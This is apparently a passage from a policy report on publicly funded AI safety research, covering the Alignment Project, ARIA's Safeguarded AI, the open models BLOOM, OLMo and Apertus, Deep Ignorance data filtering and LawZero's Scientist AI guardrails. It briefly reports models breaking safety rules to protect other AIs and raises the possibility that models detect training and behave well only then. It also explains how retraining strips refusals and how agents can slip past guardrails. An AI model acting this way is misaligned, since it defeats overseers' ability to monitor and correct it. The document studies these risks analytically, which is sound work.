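The Alignment Project has fairly loose rules on publication. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute told applicants that it would decide any restrictions case by case, depending on the project and the funder. Companies may receive an investment in exchange for shares instead of a grant, and the institute warned that investors might want to protect commercial information. Each recipient owns whatever it invents, but the Alignment Project gets a free, worldwide licence to use it and can pass that licence on.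 The licence doesn't guarantee that the public will see the invention. By comparison, OpenAI expected recipients of its earlier Superalignment grants to publish their results or make them available in some other way. Most academics will publish without being told to, however, and the institute did ask applicants how they would share their findings.

Public funding was also less steady than the announcements suggested. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. By August the UK AI Security Institute had closed applications and said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It is too early to judge the first sixty projects. The institute recommended that projects last six months to two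 years, so some may run into 2028.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds ambitious research with a high risk of failure. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began with a more specific technical plan than the Alignment Project did. ARIA wanted to keep a powerful AI in a secure facility and use it to produce narrower tools, each with a mathematical guarantee of safety.

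Suppose the operator of an electricity grid wants software that reroutes power when a line fails. The plan would work roughly as follows:

1. Engineers write a world model, a mathematical description of how power flows through the grid, what can break and how uncertain they are about it. AI assistants help them write and check it.
2. They write a specification that defines safe behaviour. It might say that no line may ever carry more than a certain load.
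3. The powerful AI designs the software and produces a proof that, in the world model, the software will meet the specification.
4. A simpler program checks the proof step by step, and people review the guarantee. Only the finished software leaves the facility.

This design could ease the conflict between sharing and secrecy. As with OpenAI's mathematical proofs, outsiders could check the result without trusting the AI or learning how it worked. They would still need to see the world model and the specification, because a proof does not cover anything the engineers left out. If the model omits the possibility of a cyberattack, the grid software could be provably safe and still fail during one. Hibbard argued in 2008 that a useful proof about an AI would have to include a proof about the physical world. ARIA's plan rests on the same premise, and most of its difficulty lies in describing the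 world accurately.

The programme had two main technical parts. Technical Area 1 covered the tools and mathematics for writing models and checking proofs, and many teams worked on it. Technical Area 2 covered the machine learning. ARIA expected the most dangerous capabilities in this second part, so it was willing to concentrate both money and control there. It planned to give one organisation £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, for all of Technical Area 2 (*TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*). ARIA's *TA2 Phase 1 programme solicitation call* (2025) invited new teams, or existing organisations willing to set up a nonprofit, and required strict plans for governance and security.

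In late 2025 the agency moved effort away from the machine-learning part of this plan and expanded the work on tools. ARIA (2025) explained that it expected AI to change society sooner than it had assumed, so the programme needed to show results faster. It also expected AI to enable more people to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, which made it urgent to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control. An earlier American military programme, led by ARIA's incoming chief executive Kathleen Fisher, had shown that programmers could use mathematical proofs to make software much more secure. ARIA hoped that AI would make such proofs faster and cheaper to produce.

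In 2026 the programme's founder, the mathematician and software engineer known as davidad, handed over its leadership to Nora Ammann. In *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA names cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications and promises to turn the tools into open infrastructure that others can use. The agency now takes proposals at any time but expects to fund only a few this way.

The change makes sense for a funder of this size. A small nonprofit would have struggled to keep up with frontier machine learning, whereas a good proof checker stays useful whichever company builds the best model. Open tools for securing software also mostly help defenders. But the new programme is further from the original aim of containing a powerful AI and releasing only the outputs that people can verify.

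### What grants cannot buy

The Alignment Project's £27 million would have paid for about eight hours of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter of 2026. The technology news site DIGIT called the fund a rounding error compared with the money going into AI development. The fund's small size matters little for theoretical research, but no grant programme of this size could train a frontier model.

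OpenAI divided the work in much the same way when it announced its gift. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* reserves work that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing for the leading laboratories. OpenAI thinks independent teams should test different assumptions and develop theory that would still matter if today's methods stopped working. This division suits OpenAI, which keeps control of experiments on its own models. It is also a good argument for grants, because laboratories that train similar models in similar ways are likely to overlook the same problems.

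Researchers are less independent when the companies they study help fund their grants. OpenAI said its money did not influence the selection of projects, which is plausible because it joined late and funded proposals that reviewers had already assessed. However, *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria. A company could therefore decline to fund research that might embarrass it, although other funders could still support the project.

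Access to closed models is a harder problem, which even the British government has not solved. The AI Security Institute tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In September 2026 it wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He admitted that a country relying on other people's technology could not assume such access would last.

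A university team has even less bargaining power. The Alignment Project can give it credits for using commercial models over the internet, but with these the team can study only the models' answers. It usually needs an open-weight model to examine the weights, and that model may lack the abilities that make the newest closed models worrying. Britain's plan for a state-backed AI laboratory, announced in 2026, is partly a response to this dependence.

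### Whether published safety research speeds up AI

The usual objection to paying for open safety research is that it can also make AI more powerful. Under the Alignment Project, for example, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose results should be easier to predict, which could help developers steer a model away from bad behaviour. They will also test whether a related change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance, a result any company could use even if it had no interest in safety.

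OpenAI answers the general worry by arguing that alignment research has to keep pace with capabilities that are advancing anyway. The British government instead welcomes some acceleration, because it expects people to adopt AI more widely once they trust it. That is a reasonable economic policy, but it will not reassure anyone who thinks AI is already spreading too fast.

Thinking Machines Lab takes the objection more seriously in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). The company offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for safety work on open-weight models. One suggested topic is whether training can improve the skills defenders need, such as detecting attacks, while adding little to those attackers need. The company presents this as a hypothesis to test, since a model that finds weaknesses in software can help either side.

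Whether these replies hold depends on how much a result helps safety compared with capability. Suppose developers are 24 months from a dangerous system and 30 months from reliable controls. A published method that saves two months on the system and five on the controls narrows the gap from six months to three. If it instead saves four months on the system and two on the controls, the gap grows to eight. Funders can rarely estimate these numbers when they read a proposal, and the researchers may not know them either.

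The small size of the grants is only a partial defence, because an idea costs almost nothing to copy. A method that cut the cost of training by a tenth would save a university a few thousand pounds and a frontier company hundreds of millions. The AI Security Institute sets publication terms project by project, so it could limit publication of such a result. But researchers can share selectively only if they can separate the safety finding from the rest of the result, and with a new training method the same equations may provide both.

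## Public money and full release: BLOOM, OLMo and Apertus

A grant from the Alignment Project would not pay for training a large language model. Three other projects have used public or charitable money to train such models and then published nearly everything about them. All three projects' models lagged well behind the best closed models of their day, but researchers could use them for experiments that no closed laboratory permits.

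### What the money bought

BLOOM came out in July 2022. French public research bodies gave it computing time worth an estimated €3 million on Jean Zay, a state-funded supercomputer near Paris. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online, started the project with language researchers in France and soon opened it to anyone. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 1,200 people registered and hundreds contributed, in 30 working groups. This resembles the volunteer labour that Yudkowsky hoped for in 2000, although the volunteers still needed a government's computer.

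BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and was trained on text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. On a broad set of English tests, it was about as accurate as the original GPT-3, which was then two years old, and less accurate than newer closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It solved 15.5 per cent of a set of programming problems at the first attempt, compared with 28.8 per cent for OpenAI's Codex, a specialised model less than a tenth of its size.

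BLOOM was also too big for the amount of text it was trained on. Its training used 366 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about two for each parameter. While it was training, researchers at DeepMind published evidence that a model should be trained on about twenty tokens per parameter. BLOOM's developers had nearly run out of text by then, so they could add only 25 billion tokens of repeated material. A smaller model trained on more text would probably have performed better for the same money.

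BLOOM's licence forbids 13 kinds of harmful use, so it is less permissive than an ordinary open-source licence. The team did publish its code, its data-preparation tools and a log of everything that went wrong in training. The project existed to produce one model, and other groups have continued the work.

One of them is the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), the institute announced its OLMo models in May 2023 and released the first ones in February 2024. It trained some of these first models on LUMI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Finland. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia promised the institute a combined $152 million for open models for science, about half of it public money.

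Olmo 3 followed in November 2025, in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe releasing every stage of its development, including all the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The larger model used 1,024 processors for about 56 days, which would cost about $2.75 million at $2 an hour for each processor.

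In March 2025 the institute reported that the largest OLMo 2 model had beaten GPT-4o mini on a set of academic tests. GPT-4o mini was then eight months old and one of OpenAI's cheapest models, and OpenAI was already selling much stronger ones. The institute updated Olmo 3 in December 2025 and called the result the strongest fully open reasoning model. *Project Greenhouse*, dated October 2026, still ends its history of the series with Olmo 3.

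Apertus, from Switzerland, is the largest of these efforts by computing time. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, and released it in September 2025. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages. The main training run used about 6 million processor-hours on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano.

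| | BLOOM | Olmo 3 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main funder | French state | Allen Institute, later joined by the US government and Nvidia | Swiss public institutions |
| Largest model | 176 billion parameters | 32 billion | 70 billion |
| Processor-hours for the largest model | 1.1 million | 1.4 million | 6 million |
| People | hundreds of contributors | dozens of authors | core team of 17, about 70 other contributors |
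| Training data | sources and tools published | published | scripts to rebuild it published |

The processors differ in speed, so the hours are only roughly comparable.

The Swiss team also wanted to show that a developer could respect the owners of its training text. It left out websites that had asked AI companies by January 2025 not to collect their pages, and removed those sites' pages from older copies of the web too. During training, the team skipped some tokens when scoring the model's predictions, which makes it hard for a model to learn a passage word for word. The team reports that this prevented exact copying even of passages the model had seen 128 times.

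The team compared Apertus only with other open models. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, Apertus scored 69.6 per cent and the largest OLMo 2 model scored 77.9. Meta's Llama 3.3, an open-weight model of the same size as Apertus, scored 87.5. In March 2023 OpenAI reported 70.0 for GPT-3.5 and 86.4 for GPT-4. Test conditions vary, but on this exam Apertus was at least two and a half years behind the best closed models. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports one user's estimate that the lag is about two years.

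The gap was larger in mathematics. Apertus scored 30.8 per cent on a standard test where Google's Gemma 3, with fewer than half as many parameters, scored 71.1. The Swiss team notes that most of the other models had an extra stage of training by trial and error, which helps with mathematics and code. Apertus did better with languages. Before its final training for conversation, it scored highest of all the models compared on a multilingual test of common sense.

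The team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. It accepts images and sound, and it can read four times as much text at once as its predecessor. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the project aims to provide trustworthy AI for others to build on, not to compete with private companies' frontier models. Schlag has also said that Apertus 2.0, already in training, will be the largest model the team can train on its own machines, though European plans for bigger public computing centres could raise that limit. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reports that the release is planned for early 2027. In the same article, Schlag justifies the effort for a small country by arguing that access to foreign AI is not guaranteed.

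### What outsiders did with them

People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times within a year, according to Ibrahim. According to DCOD's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the canton of Ticino uses the model to translate sensitive government documents, and Bajour, a news site in Basel, runs it in its newsroom to search the cantonal parliament's records for politicians who have contradicted themselves. Both can keep their text on their own computers.

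These users needed only the weights, and many other open-weight models would have worked, some of them better. Liip, a Swiss company that runs a chatbot about the city of Zurich, installed Apertus 1.5 on the chatbot's open-source version within a day. The main version uses a cheap OpenAI model.

The training data and checkpoints matter more to researchers. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues tested whether a model can be trained on too much text. They gave checkpoints of a small OLMo model the same extra training to follow instructions. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens then did more than 2 per cent worse on several tests than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. A customer of a closed laboratory could not run this experiment, because the laboratory sells only the finished model. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence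 in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses Pythia, an earlier fully open family, along with OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, to study how models acquire language.

The Swiss researchers, also outsiders, repeated part of OLMo 2's training with their own design. They found that the design made training 30 to 40 per cent more efficient, both in that test and in experiments on their own models. They could measure the gain because the Allen Institute had published the whole training recipe. Any company can use the same gain to build a more powerful model.

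Outsiders can also find fault with the documentation. European law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. AIAL's outside evaluation, *Apertus v1.5* (2026), gave Apertus's summary 87 out of 100 for transparency, but gave its general information section only 48 for clarity.

A project can also easily fall short of full openness because of the model it starts from. *Project Greenhouse*, which is building a fully open system for searching and researching the web, excluded the otherwise suitable DR Tulu for this reason. DR Tulu's makers published how they trained it to do research, but they started from an open-weight model whose original training data was not fully available.

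### Deep Ignorance

Some safety methods require control of the training data from the beginning. Most developers make a model refuse dangerous requests by giving it extra training at the end. This leaves the dangerous information in the model, so anyone with the weights can remove the refusals with a little more training. Earlier defences rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of such retraining.

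In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried to build a model that had never learned the dangerous facts. EleutherAI is the nonprofit research group that made Pythia. The researchers chose biological weapons as their test case and filtered the training text in two stages:

1. A program searched every document for technical terms that often appear in work on dangerous biology. It passed any document without enough of them, which kept the cost down.
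2. A small language model read the remaining documents and judged whether each was really about the dangerous subject. This saved harmless biology that happened to share the vocabulary.

The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the cost of training. The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology but, as far as the team could tell, no worse on other subjects.

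To test the defence, the researchers attacked their own models by training them on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (about 2,000 books) of this training, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. One modern processor could probably do that much training in a day, so the main obstacle for an attacker is finding enough relevant text. A government laboratory could find it, but an amateur would have much more difficulty.

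The method has serious limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example by a search engine. The tests used questions as a proxy for the ability to make a weapon, which nobody measured. The models were small by 2026 standards, and a more capable one might work out missing facts from the biology left in its training data. Filtering suits dangers that depend on specialised knowledge, but it would do little against fraud or harassment, because a model that can write a friendly email already has most of the skills needed to write a threatening one.

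A developer that uses this method can publish all the text it trained on, but it has to keep secret the documents it removed, because they are a ready-made collection for anyone who wants to put the knowledge back.

Even so, this is the strongest example of how full access can help safety. The experiment required control over the training data from the start, so a team with only the finished weights could not have run it. The result is also most useful to people who release weights, since a closed laboratory can monitor its users and cut off their access.

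### The Human Genome Project

Economists have measured the harm caused by secrecy in one case from biology. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with the goal of reading the three billion letters of human DNA. American taxpayers spent about $2.7 billion on it, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for much of the rest.

In February 1996 the project's leaders met in Bermuda and agreed that each laboratory would put its longer stretches of DNA sequence online, preferably within 24 hours, and that nobody would own them. This rule left much less room for interpretation than OpenAI's "when applicable", and the funders could refuse the next grant to a laboratory that broke it.

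In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter started a company, Celera, to finish the genome first and sell access to the results. Celera could download the public data and combine it with its own without sharing anything until it chose to. The public project kept publishing anyway and brought its deadline forward. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project finished in 2003.

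Celera charged companies for its data and restricted what academics could do with it. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project also sequenced it, which took two years at most. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared the genes that only Celera had sequenced by 2001 with those already in the public domain. She counted the later scientific papers about each gene and the medical tests based on it. Celera's restrictions reduced this work by 20 to 30 per cent, and the effect lasted long after they ended.

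Celera's genes might have been less interesting, so Williams also followed the same genes over time and found that research on a gene increased once it became public. Sampat and Williams (2019) later found that patents on genes had no important effect on research, on average. Because a patent publishes what it protects, the difference suggests that restricting access to data can harm research more than ownership does.

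The comparison supports full release. It shows that a funder can make openness a firm condition of its money, even during a race, and gives reason to expect that researchers will do less with a model they need permission to study. Losing a fifth or more of the safety research on a model would be serious.

But the genome was easier to share than a language model. It stays correct, whereas a model is out of date within a year or two. The public project also had several times Celera's budget and could afford to keep up. In AI, the private companies have more money. Anthropic alone spends more on computing in a day than the final training of all three public models would cost at commercial prices. Williams also counted all later research as a benefit, which is reasonable for medical tests. But some research based on open AI models makes more dangerous models easier to build, and by her method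 that would count as a benefit too.

### The gap between open and closed models

Companies release much stronger open-weight models than public projects do, though they rarely publish the training data. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed models, depending on the task. In October 2025, it estimated an average lag of about three months.

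By a different measure, the gap was still clear in late September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index of many tests compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which it presented as the leading open-weight model. Such comparisons leave out unreleased models, such as the one behind OpenAI's mathematical proofs, so the gap between open models and what the laboratories actually have is larger.

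The time open models take to catch up with closed ones affects the arguments both for and against release. If the gap is long, safety researchers who rely on open models are studying outdated problems. If it is short, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will soon be available to everyone, and no company will be able to withdraw it.

### Weights cannot be recalled

The main objection to releasing weights is that release is permanent. A company that discovers a danger in a closed model can change the model or switch it off. Once people have copied the weights, nobody can do either. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that users can remove a model's safeguards cheaply by retraining it, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident, in ways that standard tests miss.

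Licences offer little protection against misuse. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese researchers reportedly adapted one of its models for the military. BLOOM's 13 restrictions have the same weakness, since a licence is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime. Özcan and colleagues also think publishing training data and code along with the weights increases the risk, because it makes a model easier to rebuild for another purpose.

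*A Different Approach to AI Safety* reports the conclusions of a meeting that Columbia University and the software foundation Mozilla held in November 2024 with more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) argue that openness makes AI safer because outsiders can examine a model's inner workings and fix problems without waiting for its developer. For instance, someone testing a filter for harmful text may need the probability the model gives each answer, which some closed services do not reveal. Developers who run their own copy also avoid sudden changes to the model that could break their safeguards.

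François and colleagues also compare open models with the tools that security experts use to break into computers. Most experts favour publishing these tools because defenders gain more than attackers do, and many attackers would get them anyway.

The comparison is only partly convincing. Developers can usually fix a published software vulnerability within weeks, but people can't fix the human immune system that quickly if a model helps someone design a virus. The argument that attackers would get the tool anyway applies well to Apertus, because anyone who wants a capable model for harm can already download a better one. It would not apply to a public laboratory that reached the frontier and released its weights first. By releasing them, the laboratory could also lose the lead that Bostrom thought a careful project needs to finish its safety work.

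Özcan and colleagues want a model's openness to depend on evidence of its safety. Government institutes such as Britain's would set the tests, with help from specialists in biology and other dangerous fields. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model was too risky for open release but valuable to science, vetted researchers could download it or use it on a protected system. Some models might be too dangerous to release at all.

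They borrow the idea of vetted access from medical databases such as UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic information about half a million volunteers. Genetics also has graded release. Anyone can download the public project's reference genome, but researchers must apply to see individual people's DNA. This works because a leak would harm the volunteers' privacy but wouldn't give anyone a weapon. With a dangerous model, one careless or dishonest researcher among thousands could do lasting damage, so letting researchers use it on a protected system is much safer than letting them download it.

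Graded release also needs someone with the authority to refuse a release. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it might help someone make weapons. Around the same time, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a model with higher overall scores. The DeepSeek model may not have been as dangerous, since general scores are a poor guide to biological risk, but there was no common standard for deciding.

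The Swiss team decided for itself whether Apertus was safe to release. It checked by hand whether the model would help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, medical disinformation and other harms, and found room for improvement but no reason to delay. That was probably enough for a model so far behind the frontier. A public project that reached the frontier would need a stricter test, and someone other than its developers to judge the result.

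## LawZero: governments pay for a safety-first laboratory

The governments that paid for BLOOM and Apertus mainly wanted useful models that outsiders could inspect. Canada and Germany have promised far more money to LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory in Montréal that puts safety first. LawZero comes closer than any other laboratory to being a publicly funded friendly AI project. However, its founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a machine with no goals of its own rather than one with good goals.

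Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, and founded Mila, a large academic AI institute in Montréal. He changed the direction of his research in 2023, when he saw how quickly private laboratories were moving towards AGI. In *Introducing LawZero*, he compares the situation to driving up a mountain road in thick mist, with his family in the car and competition pressing the drivers to go faster.

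### From donors to governments

Bengio launched LawZero on 3 June 2025 with more than 15 researchers. In its founding announcement, LawZero (2025) listed as donors the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy had also given to MIRI, so some of the first money came from people who had worried about advanced AI for years. TRT World put the total at $30 million. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* reported that a Gates Foundation grant that August helped raise it above $35 million.

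These sums were meant to demonstrate the method, not to pay for a frontier system. Bengio said at the launch that he would then try to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to fund it at the scale of the largest models. Governments responded first. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported in February that Canada had signed a letter of intent and that LawZero hoped to grow to more than 200 staff. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a gift of computing resources from Nvidia but did not state its value.

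At a conference in Montréal on 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for the laboratory. LawZero (2026) said it would use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing capacity in Canada with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C.

The national shares don't exactly match that total. According to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, Canada is giving C$150 million and Germany €100 million, which the Polish broadcaster converts to more than C$160 million. Together they come to over C$310 million. The governments most likely rounded the joint figure or used an older exchange rate, since at C$1.50 to the euro Germany's share would also be C$150 million.

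BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, wrote that LawZero had "secured" the C$300 million. LawZero itself described only a "commitment of up to" that amount, and its website still used that wording in early December. Neither the announcement nor the press reports give a payment schedule, explain what LawZero must do to receive the maximum, or mention any duty to publish results.

### How Scientist AI should work

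*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out Scientist AI, the design that LawZero now wants to build. Most leading companies are developing agents, systems that plan and act for themselves. Scientist AI would instead explain what it observes and estimate probabilities. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into the means to act, the pursuit of goals, and intelligence. The researchers hope to limit the first two while increasing intelligence as far as possible.

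One planned use is to check the actions that agents propose. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. If the patch were for a hospital's computers, it might make patients' records unavailable.

The system's estimate of that risk depends on how it learned from text. A supplier's website may state that the patch is safe. An ordinary language model learns to predict such sentences, and so to write what suppliers write. LawZero would first convert the sentence into a record that this supplier made this claim on this date. It would record direct measurements, completed calculations and proven statements as facts, and most other text as somebody's claim. This step, which LawZero calls contextualisation, should let a user ask whether the patch is safe and get an answer instead of an imitation of what a supplier would say.

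The 2025 design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by combining the theories' predictions, weighted by how probable each theory is. Suppose the system gives a 90 per cent probability to the theory that the supplier tested the patch on computers like the hospital's, in which case the risk of losing the records is 1 per cent. It gives the other 10 per cent to the theory that the supplier tested only newer machines, in which case the risk is 40 per cent. The combined risk is 0.9 × 1 per cent plus 0.1 × 40 per cent, or 4.9 per cent, and most of it comes from the less likely theory.

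A guardrail then compares this risk with the risk of doing nothing. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the guardrail converts each probability to odds and calculates the difference between their logarithms. It blocks the action if the difference exceeds a preset limit. Say the hospital has a 0.25 per cent chance of losing its records without the patch. Installing it raises the logarithm of the odds by about 3.0, so a limit of 2 would stop the installation. If the system had used only its favoured theory, the increase would have been about 1.4 and the guardrail would have allowed the patch.

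This rule allows larger increases in risk when the risk is already high. If an action raised the chance of losing the records from 30 to 40 per cent, the increase would be only about 0.4 on the rule's scale, so the action would pass even though it added more than twice as much risk as the blocked patch. An operator would probably also want a limit on the total risk.

The last important feature is how LawZero would train its system. Companies usually train a chatbot partly by rewarding answers that people like, which can teach it to flatter them. LawZero would never reward its system for anything that happens after it gives an answer, a rule it calls consequence invariance. The training would only reward explanations and probabilities that fit a fixed set of data, so the system should have no incentive to influence whether the hospital installs the patch. Bengio and his colleagues also worry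 that models pick up human drives by imitating human writing. *AI Safety* suggests that this may explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AIs, even though doing so did not help with their assigned task.

### The safety case

In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. LawZero published its formal argument in July. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if its chance of causing a specified harm exceeds a chosen threshold even with the guardrail in place.

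They argue that, to help cause a disaster, the predictor would have to underestimate the danger on many separate questions, in ways that fit together. Very few possible predictors would do this by chance, and consequence-invariant training does not select for them.

The chance of a disaster depends heavily on whether the predictor's errors are separate. Suppose a disaster requires the predictor to underrate the danger in 20 checks, and it does so in one check out of ten. The chance of all 20 errors is one in a hundred billion billion if they are independent, but one in ten if a single flaw causes them all. The theorem assumes that dangerous predictors are rare, which the team argues for but has not proved for any real neural network. A systematic blind spot, such as training data that leaves out one kind of cyberattack, could produce many matching errors at once. Some of those errors would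 not count against the theorem, because it defines safety by what the system could reasonably conclude from its data, not by what is true.

The theorem also does not cover harm from honest mistakes, which may be the more serious gap for a guardrail because an agent can keep trying. If the guardrail misses one dangerous action in a thousand, and an agent tries a thousand versions of its plan, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one gets through. People could reduce this risk by shutting down any agent that keeps proposing dangerous actions. *AI Safety* therefore treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection among several, and adds independent verification and controls on what an agent can do.

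Another objection is that a predictor might know about a danger without reporting it. Researchers call the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) accepts that his system may withhold knowledge, but says it won't lie, so people can trust its answers when it is very confident. This works for a guardrail if the operator blocks any action that the system isn't confident about. But the guardrail will also block many harmless actions, which may tempt companies under commercial pressure to switch it off.

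An honest forecast can also change the event it describes. If a trusted system predicts that a candidate will lose an election, her supporters may stay at home. The 2025 paper suggests asking the system what would happen if it didn't exist or had no effect on anyone. That removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions, though the answer will be less accurate when people do act on it. A second copy of Scientist AI could also check a forecast and withhold it if publishing it would do harm.

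No experiment has yet tested the main claims. The team's paper gives requirements for contextualisation, a step needed to train the full system, but no finished method for doing it. In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed one experiment, which used existing models with 8 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. While a model read one sentence of a passage, the researchers either switched off some of its internal signals, a technique called dropout that developers have used in training, or added random noise to them. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions about which sentence it was reading when they did this and which method they had used.

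All the models could easily detect a disturbance and locate it, often without a mistake. After seeing some examples in the prompt, they could also learn to tell dropout from noise. One of them, Qwen3-32B, could do this to some extent without examples, and did better as the disturbance became stronger. A model that recognises dropout might be able to tell when it is being trained, and could behave well only then. The result makes LawZero's concern about current models more plausible, but it is not evidence that Scientist AI would solve the problem. The researchers needed access to the models' internal signals, so they depended on developers who had released their weights.

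### The computing it needs

At about 1.4 Canadian dollars to the US dollar, C$300 million is worth US$214 million, roughly what Anthropic spent on computing every two days in the third quarter of 2026. If LawZero employed 200 people at C$250,000 each per year, including offices and other overheads, three years of work would use half of the money. The rest would pay for about nine training runs on the scale of the one that produced Apertus. Those runs would be enough to find out whether the method works on a medium-sized model, which would be much better evidence than anyone has now.

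Bengio said in 2025 that a guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. A weaker system might not understand the purpose of a clever plan. Checking can also be expensive, since the predictor may need to consider several explanations before it answers. If the predictor costs as much to run as the agent and examines ten explanations for each action, the checks could cost ten times as much as the agent's own work. An operator could save money by checking only the actions that could do serious damage, but someone would have to decide which actions those are.

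LawZero could save on training by adapting an existing model. Bengio planned to start with open-source models, but those learned from ordinary text, in which claims and facts look alike. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Bengio in 2026, explains that his system would distinguish claims from facts because it had learned to do so from the beginning. A converted model might keep some of the habits that Scientist AI is supposed to avoid. As with the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, the full benefit probably requires training from scratch.

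The funding announced in September therefore pays for a larger demonstration. To protect anyone from frontier agents, LawZero will need to persuade a frontier company to adopt the method or find a funder with many times as much money.

### What LawZero shares

LawZero needs to share its method if it wants other developers to use it. It has put its main theoretical papers online, including a non-technical overview, along with the limits of its safety case. Outsiders can already look for mistakes in the design before anyone spends hundreds of millions on building it.

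LawZero has said much less about what it will do with software and trained models. Its research page lists no licence for them and no rule for withholding results. LawZero describes its mission as developing AI as a "global public good", but it could offer a system to the whole world over the internet and still keep the weights private. Starting from open-source models doesn't necessarily oblige it to release what it builds from them either.

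Bengio's arguments suggest he should not release the weights of a powerful version. He and his colleagues warned in 2025 that some people might deliberately run an AI that protects itself from being switched off, because they underestimate the danger, hope to profit or even want machines to replace humanity. Giving everyone a powerful agent would make that easier.

Scientist AI is supposed to be different because it has no goals, but a user can supply them. Someone who downloaded the predictor could ask it which of a thousand plans was most likely to bring down a power grid, carry out that plan and ask again. A short program that repeated the questions would make the predictor the main part of a dangerous agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not prevent people from using the predictor this way. They want to put any planning in separate code that outsiders can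 audit and that must submit each step to the guardrail. This protects a system that LawZero runs itself, but someone running a copy on their own computer can delete the guardrail.

The method could also help developers who do not care about safety. LawZero expects Scientist AI to speed up scientific discovery, and the 2025 paper proposes using it to help build even more intelligent systems safely. A company could take the parts that improve reasoning and leave out the guardrail. The risk is small for now, because the laboratory is far from the frontier and has not shown that its method makes models more capable. If that changes, LawZero will need a publication policy, which would be easier to agree on now, before it has a valuable result to protect.

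A sensible policy might be for LawZero to publish the theory, the method for labelling claims and the results of safety tests, but let outsiders query a powerful predictor only through a protected service. Independent researchers would need deeper access to check whether the predictor had hidden goals, and LawZero could provide that access on its own machines.

### Money from two governments

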